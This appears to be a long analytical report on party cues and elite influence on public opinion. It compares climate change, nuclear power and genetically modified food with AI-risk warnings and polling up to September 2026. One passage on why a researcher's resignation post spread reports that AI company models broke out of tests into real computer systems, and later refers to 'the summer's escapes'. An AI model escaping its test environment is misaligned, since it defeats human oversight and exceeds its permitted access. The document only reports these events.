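There are two common explanations for why people follow party cues. A Democrat may use the cue as information, reasoning that if Democrats in Congress have read a bill and support it, it probably does things she would like. Or she may follow the cue out of loyalty, because she wants to be on the same side as other Democrats and against Republicans. Both explanations predict that she will like a bill more when her party backs it, but they differ on what happens when she learns more about it.

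If a voter uses her party's cue in place of facts, giving her the facts should make the cue matter less. Bullock and McKay both found something like this. If she rejects whatever her party rejects out of loyalty, an argument against the party's position should have little effect on her. The experiment with Trump and Biden is strong evidence against that kind of loyalty, at least among typical partisans.

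But information alone doesn't easily explain the Danish reversals. When a party changes sides on a familiar benefit, the benefit itself hasn't changed. A supporter could infer that the party has learned the country can no longer afford it, but that takes a great deal of trust in the party, which is hard to distinguish from loyalty. Information also doesn't easily explain why self-described conservatives followed Trump to the left. If they were using him as a guide to which policies were conservative, they should have hesitated when the policy plainly wasn't.

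The information explanation also predicts that people who understand an issue will rely on cues less, because they have less need of a shortcut. In line with this, Barber and Pope found that people with little political knowledge were among the most likely to follow Trump. Cohen found that students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as other students did, but that experiment had only 54 students and relied on their own estimates of their knowledge.

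Cohen also found that endorsements worked better when they went against a party's usual leanings, which fits the information explanation fairly well. When Republicans supported the plans, students rated the generous one 4.9 on average and the harsh one 3.7. When Democrats supported them, the harsh plan scored somewhat higher, though that difference could be chance. A listener who worries about a speaker's motives, like the one in Lupia's model, has good reason to pay more attention when the speaker seems to be arguing against his own side. But Cohen hadn't predicted this result, and he noted that people might simply prefer moderates.

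Cohen also found evidence that the two explanations overlap. In his last experiment, 49 liberal students read about a government programme that guaranteed training and jobs to people on welfare. Average support was 5.0 when he gave no party positions and 3.7 when he said that Democrats opposed the programme. Students told that Democrats opposed it remembered as many details and listed as many thoughts as the others, but they were more likely to describe the work as menial or badly paid. The cue had changed what they believed the programme was, although both groups had read the same description. Cohen also asked each student to write an editorial for a campus institute that would supposedly inform policymakers. Of the students who got no party positions, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those told that Democrats opposed it wrote against it.

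A loyal voter can sincerely say that she judged a policy on its merits, because her party influenced what she took the merits to be. Parties can do this most easily when the policy is described vaguely. Cohen's students had room to imagine what kind of jobs the programme would provide, but less room to reinterpret compulsory participation or the predicted economic benefits. Hearing that Democrats opposed the programme didn't measurably change their opinions of either of those features, though it did make them think worse of a third, a tax incentive for employers. If cues about AI work the same way, they should affect opinions of "AI regulation" more than opinions of a bill whose main requirements people have read.

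The evidence suggests that most partisans consider more than their party's position, but trust their party more than an impartial reader would.

### Cues from the disliked party

Voters can also take cues from a party they dislike, by moving away from what it supports. Automatic voter registration is a useful test of this because it had mostly avoided partisan conflict. States with this system register eligible citizens when they deal with a government agency, usually to get or renew a driving licence. By June 2019, 18 states had adopted it, under Democratic, Republican and divided governments.

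In October 2018, researchers described the policy to 1,000 American adults in an online survey experiment. They told some people that Democratic leaders supported it, and others that Republican leaders, both parties or election administrators did. A comparison group heard of no endorsement. Everyone then rated how the policy would affect the fairness and legitimacy of elections. The Democratic endorsement lowered the average rating by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Republicans and independents accounted for most of this drop, while Democrats' ratings hardly changed. The Republican endorsement didn't raise Republicans' ratings, and the drop it seemed to cause among Democrats was small enough to be chance. An endorsement from both parties or from election administrators didn't make people see the policy as fairer.

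Each of the five groups had only about 200 people. The researchers also estimated 16 average effects (four endorsements on four outcomes), so about one would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result on fairness, since chance alone would produce an effect that large only about once in a thousand tries. But the result may not apply to other subjects, because voting rules can affect which party wins, which gives Republicans a specific reason to be suspicious when Democrats want to change them. The researchers also asked people only what they expected the policy to do, not whether they supported it.

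*Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) reports two survey experiments about a hypothetical American free trade agreement. Support fell when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. It changed little when their own party supported it or the other party opposed it. People who got the discouraging cues were also more likely to look for further information, which is odd if they were using the cues as a shortcut. Ma and Miles suggest that these cues made people anxious about who would lose from the agreement. They found no comparable effect for policies on tax and youth employment, which they think are less likely to provoke that kind of anxiety. AI might be more like trade in this respect, since many people worry about losing work to it, but that is a guess.

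Ma and Miles also describe an experiment that Andreas Dür and Bernd Schlipphak ran in Germany and Spain on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. People's support for the agreement fell when they learned that a party they trusted opposed it. It also fell when they learned the position of a party they distrusted, whether that party was for the agreement or against it. In a country with many parties, people may distrust a party without seeing themselves as its opponents, so its opposition to a policy doesn't lead them to support it.

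Together these experiments suggest that a party's endorsement can lose a policy more support among opponents than it gains among the party's own voters. That matters for anyone hoping a prominent politician will take up their cause. This pattern isn't a general rule, though, since the students Cohen studied and Danish voters moved towards policies their own parties supported.

### Why the estimates vary so much

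Studies differ on how strongly voters follow their party, partly because they test different issues. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2022), Tappin combined data from earlier research with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that differences between issues alone could produce a third to two-thirds as much variation as researchers had found between studies. An experiment on a single policy, such as a welfare plan or trade agreement, is therefore weak evidence about how strongly people will follow their party on AI.

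Voters follow their party more on some issues than on others, partly because of existing opinion. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), tested cues on a range of international issues with an American sample. Where Democrats and Republicans already disagreed strongly, people's reactions depended on which party a cue came from. On other issues, cues worked more like ordinary information and could move people in both parties in the same direction. A cue can't change opinion much if nearly everyone already agrees with it.

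The design of the experiment matters as well. Most survey experiments guarantee that people see the cue and ask for their opinion minutes later. In Cohen's experiment, support was lower by about a fifth of the scale when a party was opposed than when it took no position. The letters that Broockman and Butler studied moved opinion by between 4% and 6% of their scale, excluding the long letters, whose effect was smaller and less certain. Exposure probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the issues, senders and participants also differed. Sending a brief letter raised the share of constituents who could correctly identify the legislator's position by only 11 percentage points. If those were the only people it influenced, they must have moved by more than a third of the scale on average (0.039 divided by 0.108 is 0.36). That estimate may be too high, because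 some people could have changed their view and then forgotten where it came from.

Invented positions can also exaggerate effects. Researchers can tell participants that Democratic politicians support the harshest welfare plan in the country, but real Democratic politicians would be very unlikely to support it, partly because politicians try to avoid positions that their voters will reject. An experiment like this shows what would happen if a party sent a certain cue, but not how often parties send such cues.

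Experiments with real positions can have the opposite problem, because many participants already know the cue. Suppose learning a leader's position raises support for a policy by 20 points among her voters, and 80% of them learned it months ago. Only the remaining 20% can react in the experiment, so the researchers will find a difference of about 4 points. They might conclude that voters pay little attention to their leader, even though most of them have already followed her. This problem gets worse as an issue becomes more prominent, so weak effects on a famous controversy and on an obscure bill may have different explanations.

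### When party cues are strong

Party cues are likely to have their largest effects when:

- people know little about the policy, or the description leaves them room to imagine what it would do;
- the issue seems relevant to what the party stands for, unlike, in Cohen's example, the choice of kitchenware;
- people trust the politician who sends the cue, or strongly dislike the party it comes from;
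- each party is united and the two clearly disagree;
- people don't yet have firm views on the issue, although the Danish reversals show that firm views aren't always enough to resist a cue;
- the cue reaches people who didn't already know where the party stood.

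## Climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified food

Most of the evidence on party cues covers a few minutes, a few weeks or one campaign. Climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified food are useful comparisons for AI because they have worried people for decades and hardly anyone can judge their dangers first-hand. Americans' views on climate change seem to have followed party leaders, while accidents helped turn people against nuclear power. Genetically modified food has made many people uneasy even though party leaders have said little about it.

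### Climate change

In 2020, 88% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans saw climate change as a major threat to the United States, according to Oreskes and Conway (2022). Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the share of Americans overall who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010.

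The sociologists Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins tried to explain these swings in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012). According to an Ohio State University press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012), they combined 74 surveys by six polling organisations into one quarterly index for 2002 to 2010. The surveys had put 14 different questions to 84,086 people. The index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stayed between 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in spring 2009, when the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill, and then dropped back.

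The researchers then compared the index with changes in factors that might have affected it. The table combines information from the press release and a summary by two of the researchers in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012).

| Possible cause | Effect on concern |
|---|---|
| Droughts, floods, hurricanes and heat waves | None |
| New research in scientific journals | None |
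| Major scientific reports and popular science magazines | Small |
| Advocacy groups | Little, except for Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which had a strong but brief effect |
| Amount of media coverage | Clear, but coverage mostly reflected what leaders and advocates were saying |
| The economy | Second largest |
| Statements and votes by Democrats and Republicans in Congress | Largest |

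This is good evidence that concern rose and fell with the behaviour of party leaders, but weaker evidence that the leaders caused the changes. Nine years contain only 36 quarters, and the researchers had to separate at least nine factors, several of which changed together. In 2006 and 2007 prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills, Gore's film was winning awards, and the economy was growing. In 2008 Republican voting against environmental bills increased while the economy shrank. Politicians might also have found it easier to oppose climate bills once voters had lost interest in them. The result on weather applies only to national concern, since a flood could frighten everyone in one town without visibly moving a national index.

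The index also combines Democrats and Republicans, so it can't show who followed whom. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) measured climate scepticism in nearly 200 polls, some going back to 1986, and used software to track what the news media had reported. Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, including among Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula concluded that Republicans had reacted against Democrats who spoke up about climate change.

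This can be consistent with the finding that Gore's film raised concern. For example, speeches by Democratic leaders might raise concern by 10 points among Democrats and lower it by 4 among Republicans. If the parties were equally large, average concern would rise by 3 points while the partisan gap grew by 14. Advocates who tracked only average concern would think the speeches had worked.

Merkley and Stecula's polls over time are limited evidence of cause, because Democrats may have spoken more about climate change as Republicans became more sceptical. So they also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, which provides better evidence that party cues can cause scepticism, but doesn't show how much they caused over those decades. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and may not resemble the public. In the Breakthrough Institute's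 *Debate* series, Merkley and Stecula used their findings to question the more familiar explanation that a campaign by conservatives and industry misled the public. They saw relatively little evidence that this campaign had reached or influenced people directly. But it could have influenced Republican politicians, who then passed the message on to their voters.

Conservatives might also doubt climate scientists simply because they distrust scientists. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared their views on climate change with their views on evolution, which many conservatives also reject. He found that the more news conservatives took in, the more they doubted climate change, but news made no difference to their views on evolution. In a national survey experiment, he found evidence that Americans would be less sceptical about climate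 change if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Greater belief in evolution among Republicans in Congress would not reduce Americans' doubts about evolution.

Tesler's strongest evidence is that in the 1990s, before the media treated climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Conservative values alone can't easily explain why this reversed. One could object that the proposed remedies also became more concrete and more expensive, which would have given conservatives their own reason to resist. Elites also influence views on evolution, since many people learn what to think about it from religious leaders. The contrast between climate change and evolution shows that conservatives' doubts about the two have different sources, but it doesn't show that only one of them came from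 elites.

The later split fits the polarization pattern that Zaller's model predicts. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) found that Democrats and Republicans moved apart on global warming only as they learned about the issue and about where party leaders stood. However, Guber measured how well people said they understood the issue, not how much they knew about it. Tesler found that the United States was the only country where political interest significantly predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Leaders are divided in other countries too. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a comparison of eight countries, found that right-leaning politicians were less likely than right-leaning citizens to believe that humans are changing the climate. We would expect this if politicians were moving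 voters toward their own views, but it could also mean that people with strong views are more likely to enter politics.

*Counteracting climate denial*, a review of attempts to reduce scepticism, describes studies in which conservative politicians and military sources raised conservative students' support for climate policy. Among conservatives in general, military sources raised concern about climate change but not support for policy. A trusted messenger may therefore persuade people that a danger exists without increasing their support for government action on it.

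### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points in Harris polls, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Shortly after the accident, their lead was 1 point. It recovered to 19 points by August, when the accident had left the headlines. Opponents were briefly ahead after a presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points.

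The Three Mile Island accident hardly changed what people thought about the safety of nuclear plants. A week after it, 67% called them very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. Some of the increase in opposition to local plants also came before the accident. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 1976 and 60% in April 1979, but in a Harris poll in October 1978, 56% were already opposed. Another poll after the accident found almost no change.

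The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse and had larger effects in Europe. In Britain, the share of people who wanted to build no more nuclear plants, or to close the existing ones, rose from 53% in March to 75% in May, according to Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl*. Little else could explain so large a shift in two months. In West Germany, opposition to the country's nuclear programme rose from 46% in 1982 to 69% shortly after the accident, but other causes could have contributed over those four years. In the United States, Gallup found that opposition to a local plant had reached 73% by June 1986.

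It isn't clear how much of the lasting American opposition came from Chernobyl. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, said that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned this ambivalence into opposition. In 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reported that, according to Rosa, opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl had little effect.

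### Whether divided leaders make a shock last

Countries that received the same news about Three Mile Island reacted differently, which suggests that accidents alone don't determine opinion. After the accident, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but barely changed in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*. In France, opposition fell, if anything, even though 76% of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

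Chernobyl produced similar contrasts. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, point out that western Europeans couldn't see or feel the radiation, so they depended on the authorities and the media to learn what had happened. On the German side of one bridge over the Rhine, children had to keep off the grass and lettuces went uneaten, while the French authorities across the river declared very similar lettuces harmless. Protests surged in West Germany, but participation hardly changed in France and the Netherlands.

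Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute much of this to politics. After the accident, West Germany's Social Democrats resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years, and some politicians in the governing parties expressed doubts about it. Every major French party continued to support nuclear power. However, Germans were already protesting against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before Chernobyl. The Social Democrats may have made their decision partly because of those protests. The party's opposition probably helped keep the issue alive, but it's hard to treat as an independent cause.

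Renn offers a different explanation. After Three Mile Island, opinion recovered within a year in several European countries where most people already had a view on nuclear power. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no view, opinion became more sceptical and stayed that way. He suggests that people who have taken a position are less swayed by later bad news, while uncommitted people use an accident as a reason to choose a side. He expected Chernobyl to have lasting effects on opinion where many people were uncommitted or the fallout was heavy.

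Trust in those responsible probably matters too. After Three Mile Island, majorities of Americans consistently accused the company that ran the plant of concealing the danger. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of American surveys, reports that trust in the nuclear industry reached an all-time low. Yet low trust was not enough in France, where Renn reports that at least 70% of people distrusted the government after Chernobyl. French opponents also had no way to influence policy through the courts, the parties or local governments, according to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*.

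After the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, some governments decided to phase out nuclear power or speed up an existing phase-out, while others continued to expand it (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). Germany's centre-right government had extended the lives of its plants in 2010, but after Fukushima it decided to close them all by 2022. In the United States, 57% of people favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. Support did fall from 62% in 2010 to 44% a few years after the accident, but Gallup thought cheap oil and gas were a more likely reason than fear of accidents.

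*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, which compares 12 democracies, suggests that an accident is more likely to change government policy when opponents of the existing policy mobilise intensely. In the United States, public opposition to nuclear power has lasted for decades without a deep split between the parties.

Partisan division can also fade. Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2025 (*Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*). Support for building more plants has grown by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans since 2020, according to Pew Research Center. The parties still differ, but much less than on other energy sources. In March 2026, 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a 10-point gap, while the gap on wind power was 59 points (Gallup, 2026). Men and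 women differ more than the parties do on whether to build a nuclear plant nearby. 67% of women and 38% of men were opposed, compared with 57% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans (Gallup, 2026).

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food has had no disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Many people remained uneasy about it even after the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence in 2016 that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

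In 2014 Pew put the same questions to the American public and to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large society covering all fields of science. Among the scientists, 88% considered genetically modified food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, a gap of 51 points and the largest in the survey. The gap was 37 points on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change (87% against 50%) and 20 points on building more nuclear plants (65% against 45%). Most of these scientists don't study food, so their answers about it partly reflect trust in colleagues who do.

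Party loyalty explains almost none of the differences in opinion about genetically modified food. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said it was worse for people's health than other food. Party leaders had given their voters few cues on the issue. Congress passed a national labelling law that year with votes from both parties, blocking a stricter law in Vermont.

So people can worry about a technology for years without a party cue. They may still have had cues from other elites, since environmental groups and some food companies had long campaigned against modified crops. People who worried also may not have known that they disagreed with scientists, since only 14% in the 2016 survey thought that almost all scientists agreed the food was safe. Some may have had no view until Pew asked, and then answered cautiously because "genetically modified" sounds unappetising.

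### What AI has in common with each

The table compares the three cases with AI in the United States.

| | Climate change | Nuclear power | Modified food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people see the harm?** | They see the weather, but not its cause | Yes, in rare accidents, mostly through the news | No confirmed harm to health | Some harms, such as scams, but not a future loss of control |
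| **Did the parties take opposite sides?** | Yes | Only mildly | No | Not as united parties |
| **Did experts agree?** | Largely, on the cause | No | Largely, on safety | No, on how great the danger is |
| **Did people trust the industry?** | Many didn't, but party mattered more | No, especially after Three Mile Island | Many didn't | Many doubt its motives |

AI today looks more like climate change in the early 1990s than climate change now. The issue is technical, its worst dangers lie in the future, and the parties have not fully divided over it. The history of climate change is therefore a reason not to assume that a small partisan gap on AI will stay small. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the gap could grow even when only one party's leaders talk about the danger, because the other party's voters might react against them.

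AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so leaders on either side can quote distinguished ones, whereas a party that rejects warnings about climate change has to dispute what most climate scientists believe. The climate debate is also mostly about whether and how fast to cut emissions. AI raises separate questions about jobs, children, weapons and human control, and a voter could side with a different politician on each. More than a billion people also use AI, so they have some experience to compare with what politicians tell them.

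Nuclear power may be the closest match to AI on trust and expert disagreement, and it shows how a serious AI accident could change opinion quickly. If Renn is right, the effect might last longest among people who have no firm view yet. Both technologies also face local opposition, with seven in ten Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their area and 53% to a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Energy*.

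A nuclear accident has a date, a place and an operator to blame, whereas an AI system could contribute to a fraud, a mistaken diagnosis or a cyberattack without anyone being sure how much difference it made. A country can also close its reactors and switch to other fuels, but closing a data centre doesn't stop people nearby from using AI that runs elsewhere. Some heads of AI companies have warned the public that their product might end humanity, which the companies that built reactors didn't do. Such a warning may be more believable because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, but it also gives people less reason to trust the company.

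Genetically modified food is the best precedent for widespread unease that differs little between the parties. It also suggests that such unease doesn't have to lead to strict rules, since Americans who distrusted the food mostly got a label. The comparison fails on expert opinion, because most scientists disagreed with the worried public about modified food, whereas some leading AI researchers share the public's worry. It also fails on benefits, because modified crops mainly helped farmers. Shoppers rarely noticed any advantage, so they gave up little by opposing the crops. Many people who worry about AI use it every day and would have to give that up to avoid it.

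## Warnings and reassurance from AI experts and companies

The first prominent people to warn the public about AI were mostly scientists and company heads, not party leaders, so their warnings are a fairly good test of whether people follow elites when party loyalty gives them little guidance. Party still matters a little, though. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

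### The main warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

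Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

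On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that some people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

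The table shows these events alongside results from two survey questions that pollsters have repeated for years. Pew Research Center asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, or both equally. YouGov (2023), a polling company, began asking in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The YouGov column combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned responses.

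| Date | Event | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | | 37% | |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | | 38% | |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | | |
| 3 April 2023 | | | 46% |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | 52% | |
| 20 November 2023 | | | 43% |
| May 2024 | Leike resigns from OpenAI | | |
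| 12–18 August 2024 | | 51% | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | | 50% | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | | | 43% |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | | 52% | |
| July 2026 | Letter from AI company staff | | |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | | |

### What changed in 2023

The only large change in Pew's surveys came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came in those months, so the timing is consistent with people following experts, but ChatGPT was also spreading then. OpenAI had released it only 12 days before Pew's December survey began, probably too recently for most people to have heard of it, and concern in that survey was about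 the same as a year earlier.

Personal experience of ChatGPT can't explain most of the rise in concern. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used it, double the share in 2023, which was therefore about 17%. If nobody else had changed their answer, more than four in five of those 2023 users would have had to become more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern also rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. That includes people aged 65 and over, few of whom had tried ChatGPT.

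Most people must have been reacting to what they heard or read, some of it about the warnings and some about what the new software could do, such as writing a student's essay. Pew didn't repeat its question between December and the pause letter, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

YouGov's question is closer to what the experts were warning about, but it was first asked 12 days after the pause letter, so nobody knows how many people were already concerned. It was also the third question in a short poll, and the earlier ones may have influenced the answers. The later results don't fit well with the idea that people follow experts. After the extinction statement, and after governments had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, YouGov found slightly less concern than in April. A year later, concern had fallen to 36%.

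These polls differ somewhat in their samples, and YouGov's panel of volunteers isn't a random sample of Americans. But a 10-point fall is probably too large to be chance, since the April poll questioned 20,810 people and the last one 1,110. Zaller's model may explain the fall. In this model, people answer with whatever comes to mind, and fewer would have been thinking about extinction once news coverage had shifted to other topics. If so, the warnings had an effect in 2023 that mostly faded, much as the effect of Al Gore's film on climate concern did.

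Concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' summary of the late 2024 poll. We would expect this if the warnings mainly reached people who follow the subject. But it is weak evidence, because people who are already worried have a reason to read more about AI, and some people overrate their own knowledge.

### Concern that grew before Coxon resigned

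From March to June 2025, concern about extinction rose again, from 37% to 43%. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points, which the 6-point rise barely exceeds. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society grew by a similar amount, from 40% to 47%. People seem to have been turning against AI in general before the superintelligence statement.

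In Pew's surveys, the overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Between 2024 and 2026, the share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. A warning that reaches the whole country can't easily explain why concern rose in one age group and fell in another. Expected job losses may explain part of the rise among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, so jobs don't explain why they became less concerned overall.

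Other pollsters found opinion worsening well before September 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). In Gallup's polls, the share who said AI does more harm than good in general was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

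Coxon can't have caused any of this. The superintelligence statement could have contributed to the later readings, but it was about a technology that didn't exist yet, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's figure fell by 9 points while prominent experts kept warning about AI.

### Why one warning spread

Several people more senior than Coxon had already made his argument. Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million in two days. By 13 September, Coxon's post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. These counts include repeat views and people outside the United States, so they don't measure how many Americans read the post or were persuaded by it.

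Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed. By September most Americans opposed a data centre being built nearby, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Readers may have found Coxon's warning more believable because they already distrusted the industry or had just read about the escapes. In that case, the public would have helped decide which warning became famous, which is nearly the opposite of following an elite.

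Lichtenberg's other explanation is that Coxon's post set off a cascade. The first people to share a post judge it for themselves. Later readers see that many others have shared it, give that more weight than their own doubts, and share it too. Each further share then adds little information, because people are copying one another. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, and luck can decide which of several similar posts spreads widely. If this happened to Coxon's post, its huge audience is poor evidence that he was unusually persuasive.

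Polls taken afterwards can't isolate his influence either. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that, between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But within about 48 hours of the resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was promising a bill to pause AI development. Someone who became more worried that week could have been following a researcher, a company head or a senator, or reacting to the summer's escapes.

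### Agreeing with a warning and already believing it

When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning from experts in 2023, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. This doesn't show how many already believed it, because the sentence states both the danger and the conclusion, and people tend to agree with statements that sound responsible. The poll also had no comparison group who hadn't seen the warning, so it can't show whether reading it changed anyone's view of AI.

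In a follow-up survey with a new sample, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed with the statement. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some might have supported action on AI if the statement hadn't ranked the problem so high. Others said they were worried about different harms, such as governments using AI against their own people.

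Fewer people appear to accept the warning when agreeing requires a stronger belief. In 2023, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI. In mid-2026, only 27% of registered voters considered it likely. The surveys had different samples and dates, so the exact differences mean little, but the questions also measure different things. A person can be concerned about even a small chance of extinction, and YouGov's question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad it would be. YouGov also found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

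Some people did have a view beforehand, though not necessarily from experts. When Pew asked Americans to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, a notable share mentioned the films *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam suggested that decades of such films had prepared people to fear AI, whereas nothing had prepared them to fear smartphones. General wariness of new technology is a less likely explanation. When Pew asked about the internet in 1999, 62% said they liked having access to so much information, and people were much less anxious about what it would do to society.

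### Experts are more optimistic than the public

Americans are more worried about AI than experts are, which suggests that they don't simply take their views from experts. In 2025, Pew compared the views of more than 5,000 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. More of the public (56%) than of the experts (25%) were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses. About half of the experts (51%) would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Nearly 80% of the experts thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of Americans said they did.

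A larger survey found the same gap in optimism, but less disagreement about harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in summer 2024, 4,260 AI researchers from many countries answered questions that pollsters had already asked the British public.

| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
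| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more over whether AI would benefit them.

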